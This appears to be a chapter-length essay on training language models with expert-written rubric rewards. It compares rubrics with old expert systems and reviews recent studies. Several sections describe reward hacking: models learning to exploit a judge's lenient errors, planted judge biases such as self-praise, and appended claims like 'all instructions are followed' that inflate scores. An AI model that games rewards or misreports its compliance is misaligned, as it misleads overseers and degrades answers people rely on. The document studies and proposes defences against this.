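In an early trial, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The program gave a warning for every error it made, but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. A larger experiment used 21,822 sets of thyroid test results and a simulated expert, a set of rules that a learning algorithm had derived from the data. The program gave warnings for 92 percent of its errors, or 86 percent when the simulated expert corrected only the errors that came with a warning, as would happen in practice. Errors without a warning made up 0.4 percent of all cases, and unnecessary warnings about 15 percent.

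Most of the thyroid errors that Prudence failed to flag involved several slightly abnormal results, none of which was unusual alone. Prudence checks one value at a time, so it misses unusual combinations. It did worse on tic-tac-toe positions, where a square matters only in relation to the other squares, and gave no warning for 28 percent of the errors.

The standard rubric reward has no safeguard for answers that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. The judge applies the same criteria to a bizarre answer as to an ordinary one, and the formula scores both. An answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids every listed fault gets a perfect 1.0, even if it contains a terrible mistake that the author never thought of.

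A developer could try to add warnings for unfamiliar answers, but free text is harder to compare than laboratory values. Checking the warnings would also take a lot of expert time. With 1,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, unnecessary warnings on 15 percent of the answers would mean 2,400 extra checks in a single pass through the training set.

### A mistake that no criterion mentions

Some kinds of gaps in a rubric's coverage are easier to close than others. The simplest is a fault that the rubric's writer didn't list. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an example from the kind of spreadsheet work accountants do. Two attempts at a task both put the correct totals in a new column, but one uses formulas and the other pastes in finished numbers. The difference matters to an accountant because the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a figure they depend on. No criterion checks for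 this, so the two attempts get the same score and training doesn't favor formulas.

*RubricCraft* proposes comparing several attempts, checking whether the rubric registers their differences, and repairing it if it doesn't. This should help with the spreadsheet unless every attempt pasted its totals, because then the attempts would not differ on that point. Faults that all of a model's answers share are the hardest for this method to find, though an experienced accountant might spot them immediately.

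A gap in a rubric can produce a tie, but it can also make the worse answer win. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for software that nobody could fully deliver as specified. The human-written rubric required an answer to acknowledge this. The machine-written rubric checked for things like specific programming libraries, so an answer that misleadingly appeared complete passed, and an honest one with working code failed.

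Sometimes a criterion missing from the final rubric was in an earlier draft. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) tested a system that generates criteria from source documents. Its large pool of candidates covered most of the requirements in reference rubrics that reflected practitioners' judgment, but the system dropped many of these when it had to choose a short list. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because a language model decided which criteria matched and no human checked its decisions. Still, asking experts or models for more criteria won't fix a rubric if the good ones are cut during editing.

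### Work for which nobody has written a rubric

Rubrics can also leave out whole areas of a profession. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) shows how quickly expert rubrics are spreading. Recent rubrics cover Chinese legal tasks in 14 scenarios, financial research, patients' questions to a cancer helpline, and legal propositions drawn from judgments of EU courts. They mostly grade written answers, because a judge model needs text to grade.

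Written legal tasks can leave out much of a lawyer's work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) publishes 30 tasks from a collection that former lawyers at large firms wrote to represent real commercial practice. One type of task is to write questions for a first interview with a client, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. The tasks don't include the interview or the jury selection itself, although a lawyer's skill in an interview may consist of noticing that the client hesitated over a date and asking about it again. Since the tasks reflect the work of large commercial firms, they also leave out most of what a lawyer does for a tenant facing eviction.

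Developers can narrow this gap by paying for more rubrics, and recordings or simulated clients might let rubrics cover some spoken work. But developers have the strongest reason to pay for rubrics for work that is valuable, common and easy to write down. How well models do other work depends on whether training carries over from the tasks that have rubrics.

### A quality that resists listing

Other gaps remain even when an expert has a rubric and plenty of time. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design classroom activities. When a judge model scored the activities with established teaching rubrics, the largest difference between systems was less than 7 percent of the scale. On some criteria, including inclusivity, every system scored near the maximum. Teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, so replacing the judge model with a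 person would probably not have solved the problem. The teachers' qualitative feedback was more discerning, and the study concludes that standard rubrics may not capture what makes instruction good.

However, some qualities look impossible to list only because nobody has listed them. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors who grade writing often go beyond the rubric their students see. For one assignment it uses, the instructor had a private rubric that added criteria to the public one, so at least some of those extra expectations could be written down. The important question is whether such a list can ever be complete, or whether each new piece of work reveals another criterion.

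### Lists against overall judgment

D. Royce Sadler, a specialist in educational assessment, argued in 2009 that preset criteria never cover everything assessors respond to. A teacher may find an essay much better than its score on the criteria suggests. She can often say why afterwards and could add that reason to the list, but the next essay may stand out for a reason that isn't on the longer list either. Some criteria matter only for a particular piece of work, and the teacher discovers them by reading it.

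If Sadler is right, a longer rubric will cover more but never everything. His view fits Compton's claim that experts compose their reasons to suit each case.

Psychologists have produced some of the best evidence on the other side. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts, and often better. Robyn Dawes later showed that adding up the relevant cues with equal weights was often enough to match or beat expert judgment.

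A rubric reward is also a simple weighted sum, so these findings seem to favor it. A formula avoids the problems of human judges, who are inconsistent, get tired, and let one striking feature influence how they judge everything else. But the studies met three conditions that rubrics meet only partly or not at all.

The formulas used known cues, such as a student's past grades, which someone who understood the subject had usually picked. A rubric's author also picks the cues, so a rubric meets this condition to the extent that the author has chosen well, and fails to meet it where there are coverage gaps. Meehl discussed a formula that predicts, quite reliably, that a certain professor will go to the movies on Friday. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A made-up dose or a pasted total can be just as decisive when grading a response, but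 the weighted sum won't reflect it unless the rubric has a criterion that covers it.

The predictions Meehl studied also had measurable outcomes. Researchers could check whether a prisoner broke parole, and so could find that the formula was right more often than the expert. Most professional writing has no such outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts were bad or the judge had other preferences. When a rubric's total disagrees with an experienced lawyer's overall opinion, usually no later event shows which was right. So researchers can't test Meehl's main finding, that the formula beats the expert, on most rubrics. At best, they can measure whether the rubric agrees with the expert.

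Finally, nobody was gaming the scores that Meehl and Dawes studied. A student's old grades don't change because a psychologist puts them into a formula. In reinforcement learning, this condition fails because training changes the model thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score. The condition holds much better when a developer uses a rubric only to evaluate a model that never trained on it, so Meehl and Dawes's work supports that use more strongly than it supports using rubrics as rewards.

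Dawes's point about weights carries over reasonably well. The small medical model that Gunjal and colleagues trained did about as well when they removed the importance labels from the criteria. But equal weights are safe mainly when an answer that is good in one respect tends to be good in others. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example from travel planning in which the criteria conflict. Response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights, and response B wins by the same margin under another. The rubric permits both sets, so the judge has to choose which criteria matter more if the expert hasn't.

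### Fifty-one lawyers and two ways of grading

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with overall judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote excellent, good and intermediate answers for each of 30 legal tasks. Its instructions varied six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision, nuance and willingness to take a position. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then assessed the answers. On some tasks a lawyer scored each answer with an expert-written rubric, and on others the lawyer chose the better of two answers.

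| | Comparing two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the three levels in the intended order, and 0 means no relationship. The difference in this row looks much larger than the one above because the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task before ranking the levels. With around 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, even a moderate tendency to choose the better answer is usually enough to recover the right order. Individual comparisons by lawyers disagreed with the intended order about a third of the time.

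The rubrics did badly because answers of different quality often received the same number of points. This happened in about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, as Sadler would expect if a list of required contents doesn't capture an answer's depth and nuance.

But the better answers were also longer, and lawyers may prefer longer answers. To test this, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality answers in 300 comparisons to make them the longer ones. They estimate that length was associated with about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Removing that share would lower the lawyers' result from 66.9 percent to roughly 56, close to the rubrics' 54.2. This adjustment is probably too harsh on the lawyers, because careful legal analysis often takes more words, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Still, the large difference in rank correlation greatly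 overstates the study's evidence for expert intuition.

Overall judgment had the smallest advantage among the most senior lawyers. This is another reason to doubt that it worked better because it drew on tacit knowledge, since the most experienced lawyers should then have benefited most. Comparing two documents may just be easier than assigning points to one. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their rubrics may have been poor or a bad match for the qualities they varied.

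Comparisons don't record why an answer won, so Yang and colleagues suggest combining them with rubrics, for example by using a rubric to guide a comparison rather than to produce the score. They tested the methods only for evaluation, so it's unclear which would train a better legal model.

### Skills that carry over to other tasks

Defenders of rubric training reply that a trained model, unlike a rule base, may learn a general skill and apply it where no criterion exists. The most detailed evidence comes from Surge AI's customer-support experiment in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026).

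CoreCraft simulates an online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts designed the tasks and the rubrics. In one task, the model has to find the orders a customer placed within 30 days after opening a support ticket. A typical criterion for another task is that the response identifies a power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card.

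The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks and kept another 150 for testing. The model went through the training tasks once, making 16 attempts at each, with every attempt in its own copy of the shop. A language model then judged the final response from each attempt, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the response met. In testing, a task counted as solved only if the response met every criterion.

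| Test | What the model has to do | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, 150 new tasks | Support customers of the simulated shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel | Make several correct tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serve customers of a different simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

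The gains on the last three tests were 4.5, 7.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Other groups had written these tests and their grading methods, so the model can't have improved merely by learning to score well with CoreCraft's judge. The gain on Toolathlon is the most impressive, because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments, which have little to do with computer parts. The number of Toolathlon tasks that the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so it became more reliable as well as more successful on average.

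This is good evidence against the strongest version of the coverage objection. A developer doesn't need a rubric for every kind of task. The training apparently taught habits that apply to many tasks. For example, the trained model compared dates explicitly, while the original was inconsistent about which orders fell inside the 30 days. It also took 33 steps per task on Toolathlon, up from 28, which the researchers interpret as more thorough exploration.

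The transfer had limits. The trained model solved an average of only 13 percent of Toolathlon's monitoring and operations tasks per run, and it did not solve any single task in every one of the three runs. Mehta and colleagues write that the gains were broadest where tasks resembled CoreCraft in structure, but they report results by category only for the trained model, so readers can't check where it improved most.

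This experiment, like the ComplexConstraints one, had no control group, so it can't show that the expert-written rubrics caused the transfer. Practice with 23 tools might have helped almost regardless of who wrote the criteria. Mehta and colleagues list training with simpler rubrics and in a less realistic shop as future work.

The evidence is weaker still for professional judgment. Mehta and colleagues deliberately made the criteria objective and easy to verify, and the outside tests also reward definite results, such as the right tool call. Neither measures whether the model handled an angry customer well or sensed that a routine question was hiding a bigger problem. The researchers found that the model's emails improved, but the improvements they describe, such as an order reference, a delivery window and clear next steps, could easily be rubric criteria.

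A model could apply its skill at checking dates to a hundred new tasks without getting any better at the things Sadler had in mind. The effects of a rubric's omissions might carry over too. A model that learns on a thousand spreadsheets that pasted totals score as well as formulas could also paste totals in work for which nobody wrote a rubric. In a more direct test, experienced support managers would compare conversations from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and choose the ones they would want from their own staff.

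## How models exploit what the rubric or its judge misses

Training a model against a rubric amounts to a search for the rubric's gaps. The model writes many answers to each prompt, a few score well for a bad reason, and the algorithm makes those answers more likely. After several hundred steps, a rare accident can become the model's normal way of answering. This is reward hacking, and random variation and selection by score are enough to produce it without any intention to cheat. MYCIN's rules also had gaps, but nothing in the system searched for them, so a gap did harm only when a patient's case happened to fall into it. The program gave dangerous advice on cholera, for example, but this didn't make cholera more common.

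The rubric for Fred Braun gives 5 points for a suitable drug, 3 for addressing the kidneys, 2 for a later review and 4 for not making up a dose. Suppose a fifth answer, E, meets all four criteria but also claims that gentamicin can't damage a patient's hearing. Hearing loss is a known side effect of the drug, but no criterion mentions it. E scores 14 out of 14, while answer A, which omitted the kidneys but contained nothing untrue, scores 11. If E joins the original four answers, its advantage is +1.35, so training makes every sentence in it more likely, including the false claim about hearing. A's advantage falls from +0.93 to +0.43.

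The false claim earns no points by itself, since E would also score 14 without it. A coverage gap is dangerous mainly when the unlisted fault tends to accompany something that does earn points. For example, a long answer that mentions forty things will probably meet more criteria than a short one that mentions ten, but it will probably also contain more mistakes.

A model can also gain points without improving when the rubric is sound but the judge applies it wrongly. An answer that only says to "watch the patient closely" doesn't meet the criterion about the kidneys, but a lenient judge might give it the 3 points anyway.

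### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, using a weak judge and a strong judge on both medical and science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel for detecting the judges' mistakes. The panel graded answers at regular checkpoints but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of the medical criteria and 75.8 percent of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors favored the model being trained. In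 science, it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of the criteria and wrongly denied 4.4 percent.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked what the model was learning to get credit for. Their exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but didn't credit at the previous one, 25 iterations earlier:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

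N_k is 1 if criterion k is newly credited and 0 otherwise. J_k is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise, and w_k is its weight. Suppose that between two checkpoints, the model's answer about Fred Braun starts to earn credit for the criteria on the drug (weight 5), the kidneys (weight 3) and the review (weight 2). The panel accepts the drug and review criteria but unanimously rejects the kidney criterion, because the answer only says to watch the patient closely. The exploitation rate is then 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30 percent. If one panel member had accepted the kidney criterion, the rate would have been zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

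| Exploitation rate during training | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, that share again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

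The rate can overstate how much the model has learned to exploit. A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly give new credit for some criteria even if the model learns nothing, and these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit as real improvements run out. But the HealthBench results suggest that the model did get worse with the weak judge. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the model kept nearly all of its gain.

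The panel also makes mistakes. Its members had macro-F1 scores of about 79 to 81 percent against verdicts by medical and science experts, similar to the agreement between two experts on PRBench. GPT-OSS-120B did just as well, and GPT-4o-mini was only a few points behind, at 76.3 percent in medicine and 74.5 in science. A judge can therefore score almost as well as the best judges on a fixed set of answers and still be much worse to train against. The experts had graded answers from GPT-4-era models that had never trained against either judge, so the test couldn't measure how well the judges grade answers selected for fooling them.

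Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that a training judge had credited and the panel had unanimously rejected. One language model described what had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented:

- **Partial compound (36.0 percent).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some. It asks for a warning about the kidneys and about hearing, and the judge accepts the kidneys alone.
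- **Implicit as explicit (34.6 percent).** The judge fills in something the answer never stated. The answer says that gentamicin "requires care", and the judge assumes that this includes a lower dose in renal failure.
- **Imprecise verification (29.4 percent).** The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point. It explains how infections can damage the kidneys, and the judge accepts that as advice about the dose.

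The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The judges made mistakes on compound criteria even though their instructions said to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. An expert can help by splitting such criteria, as Surge's rubric writers do. The other two types are harder to prevent with better-written criteria, because the judge has to decide how far an answer may depart from the expected wording.

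A developer can also stop training before the damage grows. The weak judge's score doesn't help in deciding when to stop, because it was still rising at or near the end of every run. A better signal is the gap in likelihood with and without the rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues use to measure how much of the rubrics the model has absorbed. This gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score in all four runs, and computing it requires no second judge. But early stopping only preserves what the model has learned up to that point.

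### Physicians' criteria with a biased judge

The rubrics in those four runs came from RubricHub, a collection of machine-generated rubrics, so the runs don't show whether expert-written criteria would have prevented the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because some of their training used HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

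Researchers planted a bias in the judge to see whether the model, Qwen3-4B, would find it. Its reward was the ordinary rubric score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen quirk. The quirks were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the bonus rose but the rubric score did not.

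The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, including three of the four that used HealthBench. The model did not exploit the fourth HealthBench bias, which favored a particular format, possibly because it rarely produced that format by chance.

| Training on HealthBench's criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bias toward particular words | 44.4 |
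| Bias toward blessings | 43.2 |
| Bias toward self-praise | 36.1 |

The model that learned to praise its own answers performed worse after training than before. The physicians' criteria did not prevent this, because the bonus for self-praise came from outside the rubric and was large enough to matter next to the rubric score.

The model found some quirks much sooner than others. It began exploiting blessings at about step 68 and particular words at about step 91, but self-praise only at step 460. Early in training, answers with blessings were about as likely to be good as answers without them, so a model could pick up the habit without penalty. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training initially discouraged it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the earliest habits may be those that look most like good work, which would make hacking harder to detect.

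Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find where hacking starts in training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but no information about which quirk earns the bonus. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs and located its start with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. Many of these quirks look harmless in a single answer and become suspicious only when late answers are compared with early ones.

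A planted bonus is larger and more consistent than most real biases, so the experiment can't show how often hacking occurs with an ordinary judge. It also doesn't show what happens when physicians leave something out of the criteria, because Wang and colleagues measured medical quality with HealthBench, and a fault its criteria don't cover wouldn't have lowered the score.

### More complete and less accurate

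To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training by having the same three panel models judge them once with the rubric and once without it. They used the medical run with the strong judge, where mistakes in applying the criteria were relatively rare.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4 percent. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

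| Quality, rated without the rubric | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

This is what happened with answer E, on a larger scale. Training had made the answers nearly three times as long. They contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains much of this. They classified 12,956 criteria by whether they reward an answer for containing something or for avoiding a fault. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and absence criteria, which include checks that a statement is true, carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. For absence criteria, it fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

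The imbalance probably comes from how people, and the models that imitate them, write rubrics. A doctor can list most of what a good answer about gentamicin should contain, but there is no end to the false things an answer might say, and the doctor would have to guess which ones a model will produce. Expertise seems to reduce the imbalance without removing it. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5 percent of the weight on absence criteria and 76.1 percent on presence criteria, a somewhat more even split than that of RubricHub's generators.

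So a test written by experts can miss the same faults as the training rubric. The medical model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, even though the panel, which judged without a rubric, preferred the untrained model.

The weight that the panel's overall preference deserves is debatable, because the panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those are reasonable standards for medicine, but they are close to a rubric and favor the short answers that the untrained model tends to write. The ratings for individual qualities are harder to dismiss, because even a reader who likes thorough answers would object to more factual errors.

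The study has other limits. No humans compared the answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The link between presence criteria and errors is a correlation. As a next step, they suggest testing whether the imbalance causes the errors by training one model with the original rubrics and another with more absence criteria. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may have learned enough to write long answers with fewer mistakes.

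### Criteria against known tricks

The most direct remedy is to add a criterion for each trick that someone notices. Meta's researchers tried this in the project behind the *AdvancedIF* benchmark (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). During early training runs, the model started adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving them higher scores. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete answer whose last sentence wasn't cut off.

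They report that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison, with no count of how often the tricks occurred before and after they added the criteria. The criteria plausibly worked, because self-praise is easy to recognize and has almost no legitimate use in an answer. A criterion against false medical claims would be much harder to enforce, since the judge would have to know which claims are false.

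The team also trained a better judge. Human annotators marked whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric and explained why. Training on these verdicts raised the judge's agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers found the trained judge harder to fool, though again they give an example rather than a measurement. This kind of work may be a good use of experts' time, because one improved judge can apply thousands of rubrics.

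Adding criteria after a failure is much like what knowledge engineers did when a program got a new case wrong. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the failure. The engineer could compare the program's diagnosis with an expert's. In training, however, a trick that exploits the rubric or its judge raises the score, so a developer who watches only the reward will see what looks like progress.

Better criteria matter most for distinguishing among high-scoring answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper on rubric rewards, for the observation that rewards are especially unreliable in this range. Fred Braun's rubric can easily separate an answer with a suitable antibiotic from one with none. But once every answer scores 14 out of 14, it can't separate E from an answer without the false claim, and training gradually moves the model toward such scores. An expert who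 compared only top-scoring answers would be more likely to see which criterion is missing than one who wrote the rubric before seeing any answers.

### Removing criteria at random

Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to one fixed version of the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) borrow dropout, a standard treatment for overfitting in neural networks. At every training step, they remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three, so the criteria that count change when a prompt comes up again. All answers to the same prompt within a step face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

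Dropping criteria at random is meant to make a trick aimed at one criterion work only some of the time. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 because it gains a point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 5. But the first answer's lead is always either 0 or 10, while the second's usually stays between 3 and 7. The model therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a single trick. Yang and colleagues give this as motivation for the method but don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

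Researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and periodically checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word. They tested the models on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and on ResearchQA, which has rubrics for questions about scientific research. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72 percent. The science model did worse. Late in training, every answer ran into the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

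| 8-billion-parameter model | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: best score | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science: best score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science: average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout made little difference to a model's best score. It mainly slowed the decline afterwards, and the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who stopped each run at its best checkpoint would gain much less from dropout than the averages from late in training suggest.

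In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because the rest covered too little of what makes an answer good. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently. If three criteria all reward a clear structure, independent dropout at 50 percent removes all three only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies whichever remain usually still earns points.

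Yang and colleagues also tested the method by Tyagi and colleagues, which shifts weight toward criteria the model can currently learn from, meaning those on which its answers differ. With this method, the model averaged 27.0 percent on HealthBench-Hard late in training, lower than with no intervention. Those criteria may include ones the model is learning to game, in which case extra weight would speed up the gaming.

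Dropout takes only one line of code, but it can't help with a criterion that was never in the rubric. None of Fred Braun's criteria mentions hearing, so it doesn't matter which of them are left at a given step. The experiments don't test such gaps, because Claude graded the answers against the benchmarks' rubrics. They show that dropout reduced the exploitation of a weak judge's mistakes, at least in the researchers' single run for each condition.

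### Criteria that count only together

The newest remedy changes how the criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with points from easier criteria. Advising an emergency visit, which requires a correct judgment about the patient, may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which can go into almost any answer. Training on such rewards does little to encourage the correct judgment.

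In one example, a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." After ordinary rubric training, Qwen3-4B replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

In the proposed method, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the work. For an urgent medical case, the stages are ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels those points if the answer does something like delay urgent care.

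Suppose Fred Braun's rubric groups the criteria on the drug, the kidneys and the review, worth 10 points together, and keeps the criterion on the made-up dose separate, worth 4. Answer A loses all 10 of the group's points because it doesn't mention the kidneys, so its score falls from 11 to 4. Answer E still gets all 14 because the rubric still has no criterion about hearing. A failure clause for answers that deny a serious side effect would reduce E's score to 4 as well.

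The researchers trained models on RubricHub's medical rubrics and compared them on two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
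| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| All criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Other changes to the setup had little effect. Appropriateness was 27.1 when answers were 42 percent shorter and 25.3 with different weights, so length and weighting don't explain the drop by themselves.

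The results in the table are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this field. One overall score from the judge worked better than a weighted sum, as it did in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Here it also did as well as the new method, without any grouping or failure clauses. In science, though, the full method recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the overall score and simple grouping recovered at most 3.2.

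He and colleagues also got better results with all-or-nothing rewards, under which meeting some criteria couldn't make up for missing others. Their model passed 58.1 percent of AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6 percent when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. Mehta and colleagues had rejected all-or-nothing rewards because models earned them too rarely. But AdvancedIF's rubrics average only six to ten criteria, about half as many as Surge's, so complete successes are probably more common. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which also favors a model trained with all-or-nothing rewards.

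*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the decline in quality came from criteria missing from the rubric. If the same criteria do less damage when they count together, missing criteria can't fully explain the decline. But the table suggests that the weighted sum doesn't fully explain it either. Putting every criterion into a single group leaves nothing to trade off, yet appropriateness was still 17 points lower than before training. The paper attributes the remaining loss mainly to trade-offs between groups, which the single-group version didn't have. That version did give the model less to learn from, because in about two-thirds of its sets of answers, every answer got the same reward. Still, unlisted faults seem likely to have caused part of the remaining loss, since the failure clauses address faults that no criterion had covered, and removing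 them led to a drop of about two points.

The damage also depends on the kind of work. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. When two models compared the answers without a rubric, both chose the trained model's writing almost every time. Training on rubrics therefore doesn't always lead to reward hacking, though the researchers don't know why it didn't happen in writing.

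In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers about 90 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them only about 1 percent of the time. This disagreement makes any result that depends on a model's overall preference less certain, including the one from Mahmoud and colleagues, although their three judges agreed on the direction of every change. Experienced physicians could help settle such disagreements by comparing the answers themselves.

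Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before training starts. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made small edits and recalculated the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points with the failure clauses.

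An expert could do the same with a single rubric by writing the worst answer that would still get full marks. In the Fred Braun example, an infectious-disease specialist might need only minutes to think of the claim about hearing. Surge's rubric writers already edit answers to check the judge on one criterion at a time, so this would extend a test they know. Writing such an answer would reveal only the faults the expert thinks of.

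## Keeping rules and rubrics up to date

A specialist who notices that Fred Braun's rubric ignores hearing can add a criterion in a minute, but keeping thousands of criteria correct for years is much more work. Builders of expert systems had the same trouble keeping rules correct, and it became especially expensive with XCON, the program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation.

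### XCON and its 6,200 rules

Digital let customers choose a computer's parts from a long list, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. Orders often lacked a necessary part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which delayed production. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary software had failed.

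McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes how he built XCON, originally called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University, starting in December 1978. The program completed a customer's order and drew diagrams of where every part should go. One of its rules, shortened and put into plain English, runs:

- IF the program is placing modules in a box, and the next module is a multiplexer for connecting terminals, and a suitable rack in the box has enough free slots,
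- THEN start checking whether there is panel space for the multiplexer.

The prototype had about 250 rules. McDermott then showed Digital's experts its output on more orders. They pointed out mistakes, and he usually wrote several new rules for each mistake. Five months later the system had 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that special situations had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

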